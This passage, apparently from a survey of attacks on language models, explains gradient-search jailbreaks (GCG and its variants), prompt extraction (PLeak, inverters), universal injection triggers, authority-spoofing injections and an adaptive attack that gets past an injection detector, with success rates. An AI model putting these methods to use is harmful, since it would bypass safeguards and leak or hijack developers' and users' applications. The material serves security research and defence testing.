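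GCG differs from AutoPrompt only in where it uses its forward passes. AutoPrompt chooses a position in advance and uses them all there, while GCG spreads the same number over all positions. Zou and colleagues say this seemingly minor change has a surprisingly large effect.

To find one string that works for many requests, the search adds up the losses for several requests. It also adds up their gradients, after limiting the size of each one so that no single request dominates. The search starts with one request and adds another whenever the current string works for all the requests so far, which gave better results than starting with all of them. An attacker can also add up gradients from several models if the models split text into the same tokens. Strings from such searches had some success on closed models too.

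### Why the algorithm checks its estimates

The forward passes in step 4 take up most of the computing time. The algorithm could save them by simply adopting the token with the best estimate, but an example with invented numbers shows how that goes wrong. Suppose that an embedding consists of only two numbers, a and b, and that one position of an attack string against the bicycle shop's assistant holds a token with the embedding (0, 0). The loss depends on the embedding at that position as follows:

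ℒ(a, b) = 5 − 2a + 0.4(a² + b²)

At (0, 0) the loss is 5 and the gradient is (−2, 0), so the first-order estimate for any replacement is 5 − 2a. Two tokens are on the shortlist:

| Replacement | Embedding | First-order estimate | Exact loss | Probability of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | – | 5.0 | 0.7% |
| "pump" | (1, 0) | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.3% |
| "ledger" | (1.5, 2) | 2.0 | 4.5 | 1.1% |

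"Pump" is the better choice, although the estimate ranks "ledger" first. The estimate leaves out the curved part of the loss, 0.4(a² + b²), which grows with the square of the distance from the current embedding. This part adds 0.4 for "pump" and 2.5 for "ledger", which is much further away. If the factor were 0.5 instead of 0.4, "ledger" would make the attack worse, with a loss of 5.1. If both tokens are among the 512 candidates, GCG computes their exact losses and ranks "pump" higher.

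Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, and replacing a token is always a jump from one embedding to another, so errors of this kind are to be expected. The gradient is still useful because one backward pass narrows about 640,000 possible replacements to 5,120.

### The first results with known weights

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on two small open models. In one test, the model had to write a given harmful text exactly. The texts were 3 to 44 tokens long, with an average of 16. In the others, it had to make a reasonable attempt at a harmful request. The attacker either searched for a new string for each request or found one string on 25 requests and then tried it on 100 new ones. PEZ, like GBDA, is an older gradient-based algorithm. The percentages are all success rates for jailbreaking:

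| Model | Algorithm | Exact text | New string for each request | One string, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0% | 4% | 6% |
| | PEZ | 0% | 11% | 3% |
| | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| | GCG | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | PEZ | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 35% |
| | GCG | 57% | 56% | 84% |

AutoPrompt did nearly as well as GCG on harmful requests to Vicuna, which suggests that these rates are partly due to the target text. GCG had a clearer advantage on the better-defended Llama model and in getting models to produce exact texts. Of these tests, producing exact texts is the closest to extraction, although the attacker knew the texts in advance.

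Surprisingly, on the Llama model a single string for all requests worked on 84% of new requests, while strings made for one request each worked only 56% of the time. This may be because a search over many requests is less likely to produce a string that forces the opening words of one answer but doesn't stop the model from refusing after them.

The success rates for harmful requests also depend on how answers are judged. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) used the same scoring as Zou and colleagues, counting an attack as successful if the output contained none of about thirty phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "illegal". Under this rule, nonsense counts as a success, and bomb-making instructions count as a failure if they mention that bombs are illegal. Later studies usually had another language model judge the answers.

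GCG was still in use as a standard test in 2026. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, ran it for 150 steps on versions of two Llama models that can answer early, without using all 32 layers. They took 50 harmful requests from each of two collections and had a model judge the answers. At full depth, GCG jailbroke the Llama 3 model on 28% of the requests in both collections and the Llama 2 model on 44% and 54%. When the Llama 3 model answered after layer 15, the rates fell to 4% and 2%, and the search ended with a loss about three times as high. That model also did worse on ordinary tests when it answered early, so its resistance may partly reflect lower ability. The Llama 2 model's rates fell much less, to 36% and 46% after layer 15.

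### Changes to the search

*Claudini* counts more than thirty descendants of GCG. Some change how the search uses the gradient. MAC adds momentum, mixing gradients from earlier steps into the current one so that a single misleading gradient has less influence. I-GCG can replace several tokens in one step and starts searches for difficult requests with strings that worked on easier ones. It also uses more varied target texts, in which the model describes its own answer as harmful.

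Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, changed the scoring of candidates. They point out that GCG's estimate mixes two things, how closely a replacement follows the direction in which the loss falls and how far it moves. A distant token can score well because of its distance alone, as "ledger" does in the example above. TAO therefore makes its shortlist by direction, using the cosine of the angle between the replacement's movement and the negative gradient:

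cos = −∇ℒ · (e_v − e_i) / (|∇ℒ| |e_v − e_i|)

The cosine is 1 for "pump" and 0.6 for "ledger", so "pump" comes first. TAO then draws candidates at random from the shortlist, giving a higher probability to those with a larger estimated fall in the loss, and computes their exact losses as GCG does. The error from curvature remains, because a token in exactly the right direction can still be too far away.

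Xu and colleagues also changed the loss. They had noticed that models often wrote the target opening and then refused, or named a dangerous program and wrote a safe one. TAO first adds a penalty for typical refusals after the opening. Once the model produces the opening, TAO instead penalises the harmless continuation the model has just written, which pushes the search towards other continuations. On a set of harmful requests, GCG jailbroke Llama-2-7B-chat 54% of the time and MAC 56%, while I-GCG and TAO both reached 100%. I-GCG had already reached 100% on all three models in this comparison, so TAO could improve on it only by taking fewer steps, which Xu and colleagues report it did.

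The order was different when *Claudini* gave every algorithm the same amount of computation to attack gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI model that checks whether messages are safe. The attacker had to make the model pass requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as harmless. On 40 requests, I-GCG succeeded 48% of the time, MAC 40% and TAO 30%. Algorithms that AI agents had written did better than all three. The comparison used the plain token-forcing loss, so TAO may have lost part of its advantage. Success rates from one model and one amount of computation are also weak evidence that an algorithm is better in general.

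Text can't be changed in small steps, so other researchers have used continuous relaxations, in which each position holds a mixture of tokens, for example 70% "pump" and 30% "pedal". Ordinary gradient descent can adjust these shares gradually. But nobody can type a mixture into a chat window, so each one must finally be replaced with a single token, and the loss may rise sharply when this happens. GBDA uses this approach, but in tests by Zou and colleagues it never made a model produce the exact target text. Later relaxations include PGD and ADC.

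### Cost on long documents

Early tests of GCG used short inputs. In indirect injection, the attack string may sit in the middle of a long report, and the model has to process the whole report for every candidate string. In *FlashRT*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured the time and memory this takes. Forward passes take most of the time because there are so many of them. The backward pass needs the most memory, often two to four times as much as a forward pass, because it has to keep intermediate results for the whole text.

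Programs already save some time by caching the model's intermediate results for the text before the attack string, which are the same for every candidate. This doesn't help with the text after the string, because each token's results depend on all the tokens before it. For each candidate, FlashRT recalculates the results for only part of that later text, by default a fifth. It picks the passages that the model weights most heavily when producing the target, as measured by its attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another. For the other passages, it reuses the results from the current best string, which are slightly out of date. To save memory, it computes the gradient on a document shortened to a random fifth of its passages, and draws a new selection if 100 candidates in a row bring no improvement.

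Wang and colleagues tested this on injection, with 50 questions for each of three collections of documents that averaged between about 8,700 and 18,400 words. The injected text ordered Llama-3.1-8B to give a certain wrong answer, and the search optimised 30 tokens on either side of the order. An attack succeeded if the wrong answer appeared in the output. The table compares FlashRT with a handwritten injection and with an improved version of GCG that includes caching and restarts failed searches. Memory and time are averages for each attack:

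| Collection | Handwritten | Improved GCG | FlashRT | Memory, GCG and FlashRT | Time, GCG and FlashRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 32% | 94% | 94% | 92 and 42 GB | 70 and 16 minutes |
| NarrativeQA | 60% | 98% | 98% | 169 and 54 GB | 45 and 17 minutes |
| GovReport | 6% | 100% | 100% | 88 and 36 GB | 19 and 9 minutes |

FlashRT thus reduced the computing resources the attacks needed without making them more successful. Some experiments are possible only with this reduction. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, GCG needed more than the 384 GB of memory on the researchers' four processors, while FlashRT needed 205 GB.

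When the researchers shortened the document for the exact losses as well as for the gradient, success fell to between 54% and 64%. A rough gradient is good enough because it is only used to shortlist candidates, but errors in the loss make the search keep the wrong ones.

All these attacks assume the attacker knows the model's weights, the application's instructions, the whole document and the user's question. Someone who plants text on a web page usually knows neither the instructions nor the question, so the success rates are more useful for testing a model than for predicting how often attacks on the public would succeed. Wang and colleagues present FlashRT mainly as a tool for such tests.

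In one test, the researchers defended the main model with Llama-Prompt-Guard-2, a small model that checks the document for injections before the main model reads it. With the guard in place, the handwritten injection never succeeded. The researchers then made the attack adaptive by adding a second term to the loss, the negative log-probability that the guard labels the text safe. Because the guard and the main model split text into tokens differently, the researchers left this term out of the gradient and used it only to score candidates. FlashRT got past both models in 92% of attempts on MuSiQue, 86% on NarrativeQA and 74% on GovReport.

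## 2024: gradient search aimed at hidden prompts and at the assigned task

GCG and related methods search for an input that makes the model likely to output a chosen text, so the attacker has to choose that text first. The attacker can make it up for a jailbreak or for hijacking an application, which means getting the model to drop its assigned task and do something else. In prompt extraction, however, the target text is the system prompt itself, which the attacker doesn't know.

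The target is also long, and every token of an extraction has to be correct. The harmful texts that Zou and colleagues used GCG to make models output word for word averaged 16 tokens, while the system prompts that Hui and colleagues attacked on Poe averaged about 97.

### One query for many prompts

In PLeak, the attack Hui and colleagues designed, the attacker doesn't know the hidden prompt, so he works with stand-in prompts whose text he knows. He searches for a single query that makes his own copy of an open model repeat whichever stand-in it is given. To attack the bicycle shop, he might use the prompts of a bakery, an insurance office and a dozen other businesses. A query that extracts all of these can't depend on the wording of any one, so it has a fair chance of extracting PEDAL20 as well.

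The loss for a query q combines the token-forcing losses for the whole set D of stand-in prompts:

ℒ(q) = − Σ_{p′ ∈ D} (1/n) Σᵢ log Pr(p′ᵢ | p′ ⊕ q, p′₁ … p′ᵢ₋₁)

Each stand-in prompt p′ is both part of the input and the target, and n is its length in tokens. Dividing by n keeps long prompts from dominating the sum. Since the target changes with the input, a query that only makes one phrase more likely improves the sum very little.

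Giving an objective of this kind to GCG worked badly on most of the prompts that the researchers tried. They therefore added an incremental search, which starts with only the first t tokens of each stand-in prompt:

ℒ(q, t) = − Σ_{p′ ∈ D} (1/t) Σᵢ₌₁ᵗ log Pr(p′ᵢ | p′ ⊕ q, p′₁ … p′ᵢ₋₁)

The search proceeds as follows:

1. It starts from a query of 8 to 16 random tokens and sets t to 30 or 50, depending on the collection of prompts.
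2. It goes through the query position by position. At each one, it uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, computes their exact losses and keeps the best.
3. It repeats these passes until the query stops changing.
4. It raises t by another 30 or 50 tokens and continues from the current query, until t covers the longest stand-in prompt. Prompts with fewer than t tokens drop out of the round.

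Early tokens matter most because the model writes from left to right, and once it has written the beginning of a prompt that is still in its input, it tends to continue copying. An example with invented numbers shows why this makes short targets useful. In a stand-in prompt of 90 tokens, the first token has a probability of only 8% because a refusal is more likely, but each later token has a probability of 95% once the earlier ones are in place. One replacement in the query raises only the first token's probability, to 60%, which lowers the summed loss over all 90 tokens by 2.0. Another leaves the first token's probability unchanged and raises that of each of the other 89 to 98%, which lowers the loss by 2.8.

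A search over the whole prompt would choose the second replacement. An application that always picks the most probable token would then still refuse, whereas the first replacement would have made it recite everything. With t = 30, the second replacement improves only 29 tokens and lowers the loss by just 0.9, so the search chooses the first. The researchers' tests fit this explanation. On prompts averaging 190 tokens, accuracy fell as they increased the step from 50 tokens to 200, at which point the search covers most prompts almost immediately.

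### Comparing the answers

An answer may contain a greeting or an explanation as well as the system prompt, so the attacker sends several prepared queries and looks for sentences shared by any two answers. He takes the longest text found this way as his guess, because the additions tend to differ between answers while the prompt stays the same. Zhang and colleagues had trained a separate model to compare extractions, but a simple text comparison is enough here.

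A query can also ask for the prompt in a slightly altered form, such as with an extra symbol in each sentence. The attacker then removes the symbols before comparing the answers. Zhang and colleagues had used similar requests to get past an output filter.

### Results with known weights

Hui and colleagues tested PLeak on five open models (GPT-J, OPT, Falcon, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna) and five collections of prompts. Preparing a query took about two hours on an A100, a graphics processor common in AI research, for a model with seven billion parameters. In these tests the surrogate had the same architecture as the target. They compared PLeak with the handwritten queries of Zhang and colleagues and with versions of two jailbreaking algorithms, GCG and AutoDAN, that they had adapted for extraction. The table gives the extraction rates on LLaMA-2 by substring match:

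| Prompts | Average tokens | Handwritten | Adapted GCG | Adapted AutoDAN | PLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA (social situations) | 23 | 48.0% | 38.7% | 44.5% | 87.1% |
| Tomatoes (film reviews) | 51 | 11.7% | 6.3% | 2.8% | 76.1% |
| Financial (economic news) | 57 | 11.3% | 5.3% | 1.9% | 92.7% |
| Roles (characters to play) | 77 | 48.0% | 86.7% | 85.8% | 99.2% |
| SQuAD2 (reading comprehension) | 190 | 36.3% | 1.6% | 27.0% | 93.8% |

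The adapted jailbreaking algorithms did well only on the role descriptions, which follow a common pattern. The researchers say this makes it relatively easy to find a query that works on them. PLeak did well on all five collections, including the longest prompts. It recovered an average of 82% of the prompts by exact match across all 25 combinations of model and collection. The rate is sometimes much lower under the stricter measure. For SIQA on LLaMA-2, it falls from 87.1% to 32.7%.

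PLeak's lead over handwritten queries also depends on the model. GPT-J and OPT are plain text predictors that were not trained to follow instructions, and the handwritten queries recovered none of the financial prompts from either. The gap was much smaller on Vicuna, which was trained on conversations. PLeak recovered 79.9% of the financial prompts from it, and the queries of Zhang and colleagues recovered 62.4%. Ordinary requests work better on models that do what people ask, as current chat models do.

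The attack needs few stand-in prompts. For role descriptions on LLaMA-2, exact matches rose from 40.1% with two stand-in prompts to 72.8% with eight. The main experiment, which used 16 according to the paper, had the same 72.8% rate. On OPT, lengthening the query from 8 to 10 tokens raised exact recovery of the reading-comprehension prompts from 42.9% to 90.2%, but going from 16 to 18 tokens brought no further benefit.

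Exact recovery also depends on how the application picks its tokens. In one test on LLaMA-2, the rate was 97.1% with beam search, which looks for the most probable answer as a whole, and 55.7% with random sampling. The same English-trained queries recovered 57.4% of Chinese film-review prompts and 48.9% of German ones. The researchers call these rates on par with English, although their main result for English prompts from that collection was 75.5%.

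A sentence telling the model to ignore extraction attempts, like the one in the bicycle shop's prompt, gave little protection. PLeak still recovered 90.6% of the SIQA prompts by substring match, because the sentence becomes part of the text to copy. Putting the system prompt in quotation marks lowered the rate to 48.5%, but none of the stand-in prompts had been in quotation marks. An attacker who expected them could train on prompts that were.

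### Fifty applications on Poe

To test real products, Hui and colleagues chose 50 applications on Poe at random from those with public system prompts, so that they could check the results. They prepared four queries on LLaMA-2, using role descriptions as stand-ins. Applications on Poe can run on various models, including ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2, and the researchers didn't know which ones they were attacking. The table gives the share of system prompts each attack extracted:

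| Attack | Exact match | Substring match |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, Perez and Ribeiro | 2% | 16% |
| Handwritten, Zhang and colleagues | 20% | 24% |
| Adapted GCG | 8% | 10% |
| Adapted AutoDAN | 18% | 26% |
| PLeak, one query | 42% | 60% |
| PLeak, four queries | 68% | 72% |

Comparing four answers raised exact matches by 26 percentage points but substring matches by only 12, so much of the benefit probably came from removing surplus text. The 68% represents 34 of 50 applications, a sample small enough that the rate for all such applications could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 79%.

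The gradient search explains only part of this lead. PLeak's queries on Poe also asked for the prompt in an altered form, which the researchers estimate raised the substring score by around 50 points. The paper mentions no such request in the other attacks. Without that gain, PLeak would have done about as well as the handwritten queries or worse. The researchers suspect that some applications had filters, perhaps unintentional ones, that blocked an unaltered prompt. One of PLeak's queries is also almost ordinary English and includes a request for a spelling check, a trick that Perez and Ribeiro had already used in 2022.

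The researchers also added their own filter, which deleted any sentence of the system prompt from the answer. PLeak still recovered 30% of the prompts exactly, while the other attacks recovered none. The researchers reported the leaks to Poe in December 2023 and had not received a response when they published.

### Queries carried from one model to another

The Poe experiment involved unknown models, so the researchers also measured transfer between open models with different architectures. Every figure below is a substring-match rate for extracting role descriptions. The rows show the model on which they prepared the query and the columns the model they attacked:

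| Prepared on | GPT-J | OPT | Falcon | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | – | 98.4% | 63.4% | 81.4% |
| OPT | 94.5% | – | 86.6% | 93.3% |
| Falcon | 80.7% | 99.6% | – | 78.7% |
| LLaMA-2 | 91.7% | 100% | 95.3% | – |

These rates are high, but the role descriptions were the easiest prompts to extract. In a separate test, queries prepared on any of the other four collections recovered at least 98% of the role descriptions. A query prepared on role descriptions recovered only 75.8% of the financial prompts and 52.9% of the film-review prompts, which contain worked examples as well as instructions. The stand-in prompts used to prepare a query therefore need to resemble the real prompt in structure, which an outsider has to guess.

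Transfer became less reliable when both the model and the type of prompt differed. With queries prepared on SIQA prompts, the researchers extracted between 39.2% and 99.4% of the role descriptions, depending on the pair of models. They excluded Vicuna, the only model in the study trained on conversations, from all these tests. The prompts were also short by later standards, and extracting long, structured system prompts became a separate problem for the automated attacks that followed.

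### Triggers that make a model obey planted text

A leaked prompt can help an attacker take over the application. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes a vulnerability in Windsurf, a programming agent. Attackers who knew the logic in its leaked prompt could misuse a poorly protected URL-reading tool and send out sensitive configuration files. But attackers can also hijack an application without knowing its prompt. In 2024, several groups used gradients to search for injections that would work regardless of the application's instructions.

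In *Neural Exec*, Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024) divided an injection into a payload (the instruction the attacker wants the model to follow) and a trigger (the text that gets the model to treat the payload as an instruction). In the handwritten attacks of 2022, the trigger was often an order to ignore what came before. The researchers looked for triggers that would work with any payload in any application, so that an attacker would need only one search for each model.

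Such a trigger needs a different target for every payload, and the researchers used the model to produce them. They gave it each payload on its own and recorded the answer. The search then tried to make that same answer probable when the payload appeared inside another application's prompt, by maximising:

E_{a,c} [ Pr( f_θ(a) | c[T(a)] ) ]

Here a is a payload, f_θ(a) is the model's answer to it alone, T(a) is the payload with the trigger around it, and c[ ] is a prompt with a gap for the attacker's text. E is the average over many payloads and prompts. An extraction attacker can't produce his target by running the model, because that won't reveal what the developer wrote.

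The payloads came from about 50,000 instructions for training the open model Alpaca. The researchers built the prompts by combining tasks, such as translating a text or documenting program code, with passages of ordinary text, which allowed about a million combinations. The search follows GCG, but it draws a new batch of prompts and payloads at each step and at first replaces several tokens at once. Like PLeak, it favours the beginning of the target. The first token of a 100-token answer counts about four times as much in the loss as the fiftieth.

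Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software cuts documents into chunks, represents each chunk and the user's question as vectors, and gives the model only the chunks closest to the question. The software may cut a planted instruction in half or leave out the chunk that contains it. The researchers therefore excluded line breaks from the trigger, because the software tends to cut there, and trained the trigger in the middle of ordinary passages. An attacker can write such a passage to match a question he expects. The researchers also penalised triggers that changed the passage's vector too much.

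On 100 new combinations of prompt and payload, these injections succeeded 91% of the time on average across four open models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and OpenChat3.5. That is at least twice the rate of the best of 12 handwritten triggers. Another language model judged the answers and counted partial successes, in which the target model did both the attacker's task and the user's. The 91% rate also applies only to injections that reached the model. In a separate simulation with chunks of 500 characters, a common setting, the software passed on the complete injection about 80% of the time. If the two rates are independent, roughly 73% of attacks would succeed overall.

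The triggers mix fragments of program code with odd words. Many also contain near-copies of the role markers in a chat template, although the search had no access to the exact markers. This fits the later finding by Ye and colleagues that models respond to the style of a role as well as to its markers. Two triggers found with identical settings but different random starting points shared only 5% of their tokens, so a filter that checks for known triggers would miss most new ones.

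Triggers usually worked best on the model they were made for. The one for OpenChat3.5 did worse than the best handwritten trigger on two of the three other models. When the search started from a handwritten trigger, the result succeeded somewhat less often on the original model but worked better on others. Triggers also kept working after the model was trained further. One for Mistral-7B did better than the best handwritten trigger on all five retrained versions that the researchers tried. They also wrote a new trigger by hand, based on patterns from their searches, and it succeeded about five times as often on GPT-4 as the earlier handwritten ones.

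### One injection for many requests

In *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) instead searched for the complete injected text, up to 150 tokens, for one fixed purpose at a time. The attacker again doesn't know what the user will ask. The researchers distinguished three kinds of goal. In the bicycle shop example, a planted review with a static goal makes the assistant give every customer the same false warning and nothing else. With a semi-dynamic goal, the assistant gives the warning and then answers the customer's question. With a dynamic goal, the assistant includes the customer's question in the false reply, for example by saying that it can't compare two pumps until the customer sends a password.

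The target text depends on the goal. For a static goal, it consists of the attacker's message and the token that ends an answer. For the other goals, the program inserts each user instruction from the training data into the target, followed by words that lead the model to continue. The researchers treat prompt extraction as a variant of the semi-dynamic goal, with the hidden instruction in the target. As in PLeak, the attacker must already know the instructions used in the search.

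The algorithm is GCG with momentum, which carries earlier gradients over into the current step. After training on only five examples, the researchers tested the injections on 1,400 texts from seven tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, with Llama-2-7b-chat as the only model. The table shows the injection success rates:

| Goal | Handwritten attacks | GCG | GCG with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
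| Static | 0% | 79% | 81% |
| Semi-dynamic | 0% | 14% | 35% |
| Dynamic | 0% | 29% | 34% |

Static goals required the model to write exactly the chosen message. For the other goals, the answer had to contain a keyword and be relevant to the user's request, as judged by GPT-4. Momentum made little difference for static goals but more than doubled the success rate for semi-dynamic ones.

All three handwritten attacks may have had success rates of zero partly because their goals were malicious, such as sending users to a fraudulent website. Earlier tests had asked models to switch to another harmless task. Llama-2-7b-chat has safety training that can make it refuse malicious goals, so the success rates measure jailbreaking as well as injection.

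Liu and colleagues then tested their attack against five simple defences, including paraphrasing the external text and reminding the model of its original task. The defences reduced the average success rate for static goals by 32%. An adaptive attack, which accounted for the defences' changes to the text during the search, brought it back to 85% of its original level. The researchers acknowledge that their strings remain vulnerable to perplexity filters, which flag text to which a language model assigns very low probability, but object that running another model for this takes a lot of computation.

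In *Imprompter* (2024), Fu and colleagues used optimised text to make agents disclose their users' data. An attacker who doesn't know the data can't write out the target text in advance, so this kind of hijacking shares a difficulty with prompt extraction.

### Optimised injections in long documents

By 2026, models were reading whole papers and email threads, in which an injection makes up only a small part of the input. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested injections in documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The model had to review a scientific paper, screen a CV, summarise an email thread or review a code change. The attacker wanted a high score for the paper, a place on the shortlist, a link in the summary or approval of the code.

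The researchers used GCG in two ways. In one, they optimised a new injection for each document. In the other, they found a single string that joins the document to the injected instruction and reused it. They compared these with older handwritten methods and with a new one, "authority spoofing", in which the injected text claims to come from someone in charge, such as the conference organisers. The table gives injection success rates on Llama-3.1-8B without defences, with 100 synthetic documents for each task:

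| Task | No attack | Older handwritten methods combined | Authority spoofing | GCG, reusable string | GCG, new for each document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CV screening | 7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email summary | 0% | 25% | 70% | 71% | 81% |
| Code review | 13% | 33% | 87% | 87% | 92% |

Optimised attacks clearly outperformed the older handwritten ones, but authority spoofing, a false claim of authority in plain English, did as well as the reusable optimised string. The benchmark's text nevertheless concludes that optimised attacks clearly outperform handwritten ones in general. A separate search for each document added only 11 points on email and 5 on code. Each rate has a margin of error of up to almost 10 points, so the gain on code may be due to chance. The gain on email is also doubtful, because the paper's section on defences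 gives a rate of 97%, not 70%, for authority spoofing on undefended email summaries.

Using FlashRT, Wang and colleagues found a much larger advantage for optimised injections on the same model, but their attack had to produce a specific wrong answer, and they used a different handwritten injection. The benefit of knowing the weights therefore depends on the goal and on how good the handwritten alternative is. Authority spoofing does not require the weights. Averaged over the four tasks, it succeeded 61% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, compared with 8% without an injection.

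*LongPIBench* tested defences only against authority spoofing, so its results don't show how well they would work against optimised strings. Many of the defences failed even against authority spoofing. Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to resist injection, gave the attacker's result for every paper and CV, 71% of code reviews and 40% of email summaries. Detectors were poor at distinguishing injected documents from clean ones. Prompt Guard 2 missed at most 5% of the injections in any task but raised false alarms on 41% to 95% of the clean documents, while a detector based on the language model DeBERTa flagged no documents.

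Meta-SecAlign-8B had allowed almost no attacks on earlier benchmarks with short inputs. Those benchmarks also used different tasks, so the comparison alone can't show that length caused the failures. Liu and colleagues report that adding harmless text had an effect by itself in controlled tests. They suggest that the extra text may dilute the signal a defence relies on, or that the positions of the trusted and injected instructions may change their influence, but they have not yet tested either explanation.

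## 2023 to 2025: recovering a hidden prompt from outputs and internal states

PLeak and the handwritten extraction queries get a model to write out its system prompt, so a filter that recognises the prompt in the answer can block some of these attacks. But an attacker can also infer a prompt from answers that repeat none of it. Suppose the bicycle shop adds a sentence telling its assistant to favour the shop's own brand. The assistant may never mention this instruction, but customers can still notice that it keeps suggesting the same brand. The model computes every probability from an input that includes the whole system prompt, so each token of the prompt can affect every answer, if only slightly.

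### Comparing candidate prompts

An attacker who knows the weights can measure this effect by computing how probable an answer is under any candidate prompt p. Suppose he has sent the queries q₁ to qₙ, each in a new conversation, and received the answers y₁ to yₙ. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that p is the real prompt:

P(p | y₁ … yₙ) = P(p) × Pr(y₁ … yₙ | p) / Pr(y₁ … yₙ)

P(p) is the probability he gave the candidate before he saw any answers. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so he can leave it out when comparing them. The service generates each answer separately, which makes the probability of all the answers a product:

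P(p | y₁ … yₙ) ∝ P(p) × Pr(y₁ | p ⊕ q₁) × … × Pr(yₙ | p ⊕ qₙ)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to". One forward pass on a known answer gives each factor. The attacker also has to know how the application picks its tokens. A higher temperature, for example, makes the choice more random and changes all the probabilities.

Let candidate A be the shop's prompt without the sentence about its own brand, and candidate B the prompt with it. The attacker starts out thinking that A has a probability of 80% and B 20%. He asks three ordinary questions and computes how probable each answer is under both candidates (the numbers are invented):

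| Question | Answer | Probability under A | Probability under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which chain fits my bicycle? | A chain of the shop's own brand | 0.004 | 0.020 |
| How do I return a helmet? | The returns procedure | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| Which pump is best? | A pump of the shop's own brand | 0.002 | 0.012 |

The three probabilities multiply to 0.00000024 for A and 0.00000648 for B, which is 27 times as much. A was four times as probable as B at the start, so B is now 6.75 times as probable as A, and the attacker should give it a probability of 87%. Real answers are longer and have far smaller probabilities, but the calculation depends only on the ratios between them.

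The test is much weaker for details that hardly affect the answers. If two candidate prompts differ only in the discount code (PEDAL20 or PEDAL25), advice about chains has almost the same probability under both, so the attacker would need a great many such answers to tell them apart.

Scoring a candidate prompt takes little compute, but the attacker has to find it first. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^122 possible prompts of 27 tokens, the length of the shop's original. Gradients can guide the search, with the observed answers as the target text. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes a search of this kind for the prompt that makes a set of sampled outputs most probable. The search often found a string that people couldn't understand but that affected the model much as the original prompt did. Such a string may be enough for a rival who only wants a working copy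 of the assistant. It can score well on the answers, and only P(p) lowers its score, because a developer is unlikely to have written it.

Other researchers have trained a second model, called an inverter, on pairs of prompts and outputs. It learns what prompts usually look like and how they affect the output, then generates a guess at the hidden prompt directly from an output. Knowing the weights helps too, because the attacker can produce training pairs by running his own copy of the model on as many invented prompts as he likes. He could then use the likelihood test to choose between the inverter's guesses.

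### Reading the next-token probabilities

Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, trained an inverter to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the probabilities that a model computes for the first token after it. Llama 2 computes 32,000 of these probabilities, though it uses them only to pick one token. To see how much information they contain, the researchers replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym and compared the probabilities before and after. Even when the replaced word was far back in the text and the change hardly affected the probable tokens, the stored probabilities still differed. Much of the information is therefore in the probabilities of tokens that the model would almost never pick.

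The inverter was a version of T5-base, a language model with 222 million parameters. The researchers trained it on Instructions-2M, a collection of 2.33 million user and system prompts, and limited the text to 64 tokens. On new prompts from the same collection, it recovered 26.6% exactly from Llama-2-7B and 23.4% from the chat version. The token F1 scores, which measure how many tokens the guess and the original share regardless of order, were 78 and 76 out of 100. Wrong guesses often had the right structure but the wrong names. In one, a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* became a question about Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. A code like PEDAL20 would probably be at least as hard to recover as a book title.

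For comparison, Morris and colleagues tried 20 handwritten extraction queries. The best one recovered 36.5% of the prompts exactly from the plain Llama model, more than the inverter did, but none of them recovered any prompt exactly from the chat model. The chat model result understates how well handwritten queries can work, because the researchers had told the model not to reveal its prompt and scored each query separately. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito did neither and had much more success with the Llama-2-chat models.

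The inverter also performed worse on prompts unlike those in its training collection and on other models. On the chat model, exact recovery fell to 8.2% for programming requests and 6.6% for a set of questions from conversations with an AI assistant. Neither set was in the training collection. When the researchers applied the inverter for the 7B chat model to larger versions, its F1 score fell from 76 to 44 on the 13B model and 43 on the 70B model.

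Few services return the whole list of probabilities, but some let users raise the score of a chosen token. The smallest increase that makes it the model's top-ranked token equals the gap between its original score and the highest score. An attacker can reconstruct the list by measuring this gap for every token in the vocabulary, which takes a separate series of queries for each one. Nearly the whole list is needed, because the inverter did poorly with only part of it. The researchers concluded that the only foolproof protection was to return nothing but text and always pick the most probable token.

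### Inferring a prompt from ordinary answers

Returning only text protects a prompt less than that advice suggests. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) introduced output2prompt, an inverter that reconstructs a prompt from about 64 ordinary answers and needs no probabilities. To recover a system prompt, the attacker asks the application to describe itself, suggest questions, list situations in which it would be useful and compare itself with ChatGPT. A real customer might ask for any of these, so a filter that looks for suspicious queries would not flag them. Researchers later used the attack as a standard test of defences, including PromptKeeper.

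Output2prompt also uses T5-base. It encodes each answer separately and combines the results only when it writes its guess, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of answers, with little loss of accuracy. A normal encoder relates every input token to every other, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of answers. Training used 30,000 prompts and took four hours on one graphics processor. On prompts from Instructions-2M, Output2prompt recovered 21.1% exactly from Llama-2-7B-chat and 41.0% from the plain model. Raising the number of answers from 64 to 256 hardly helped.

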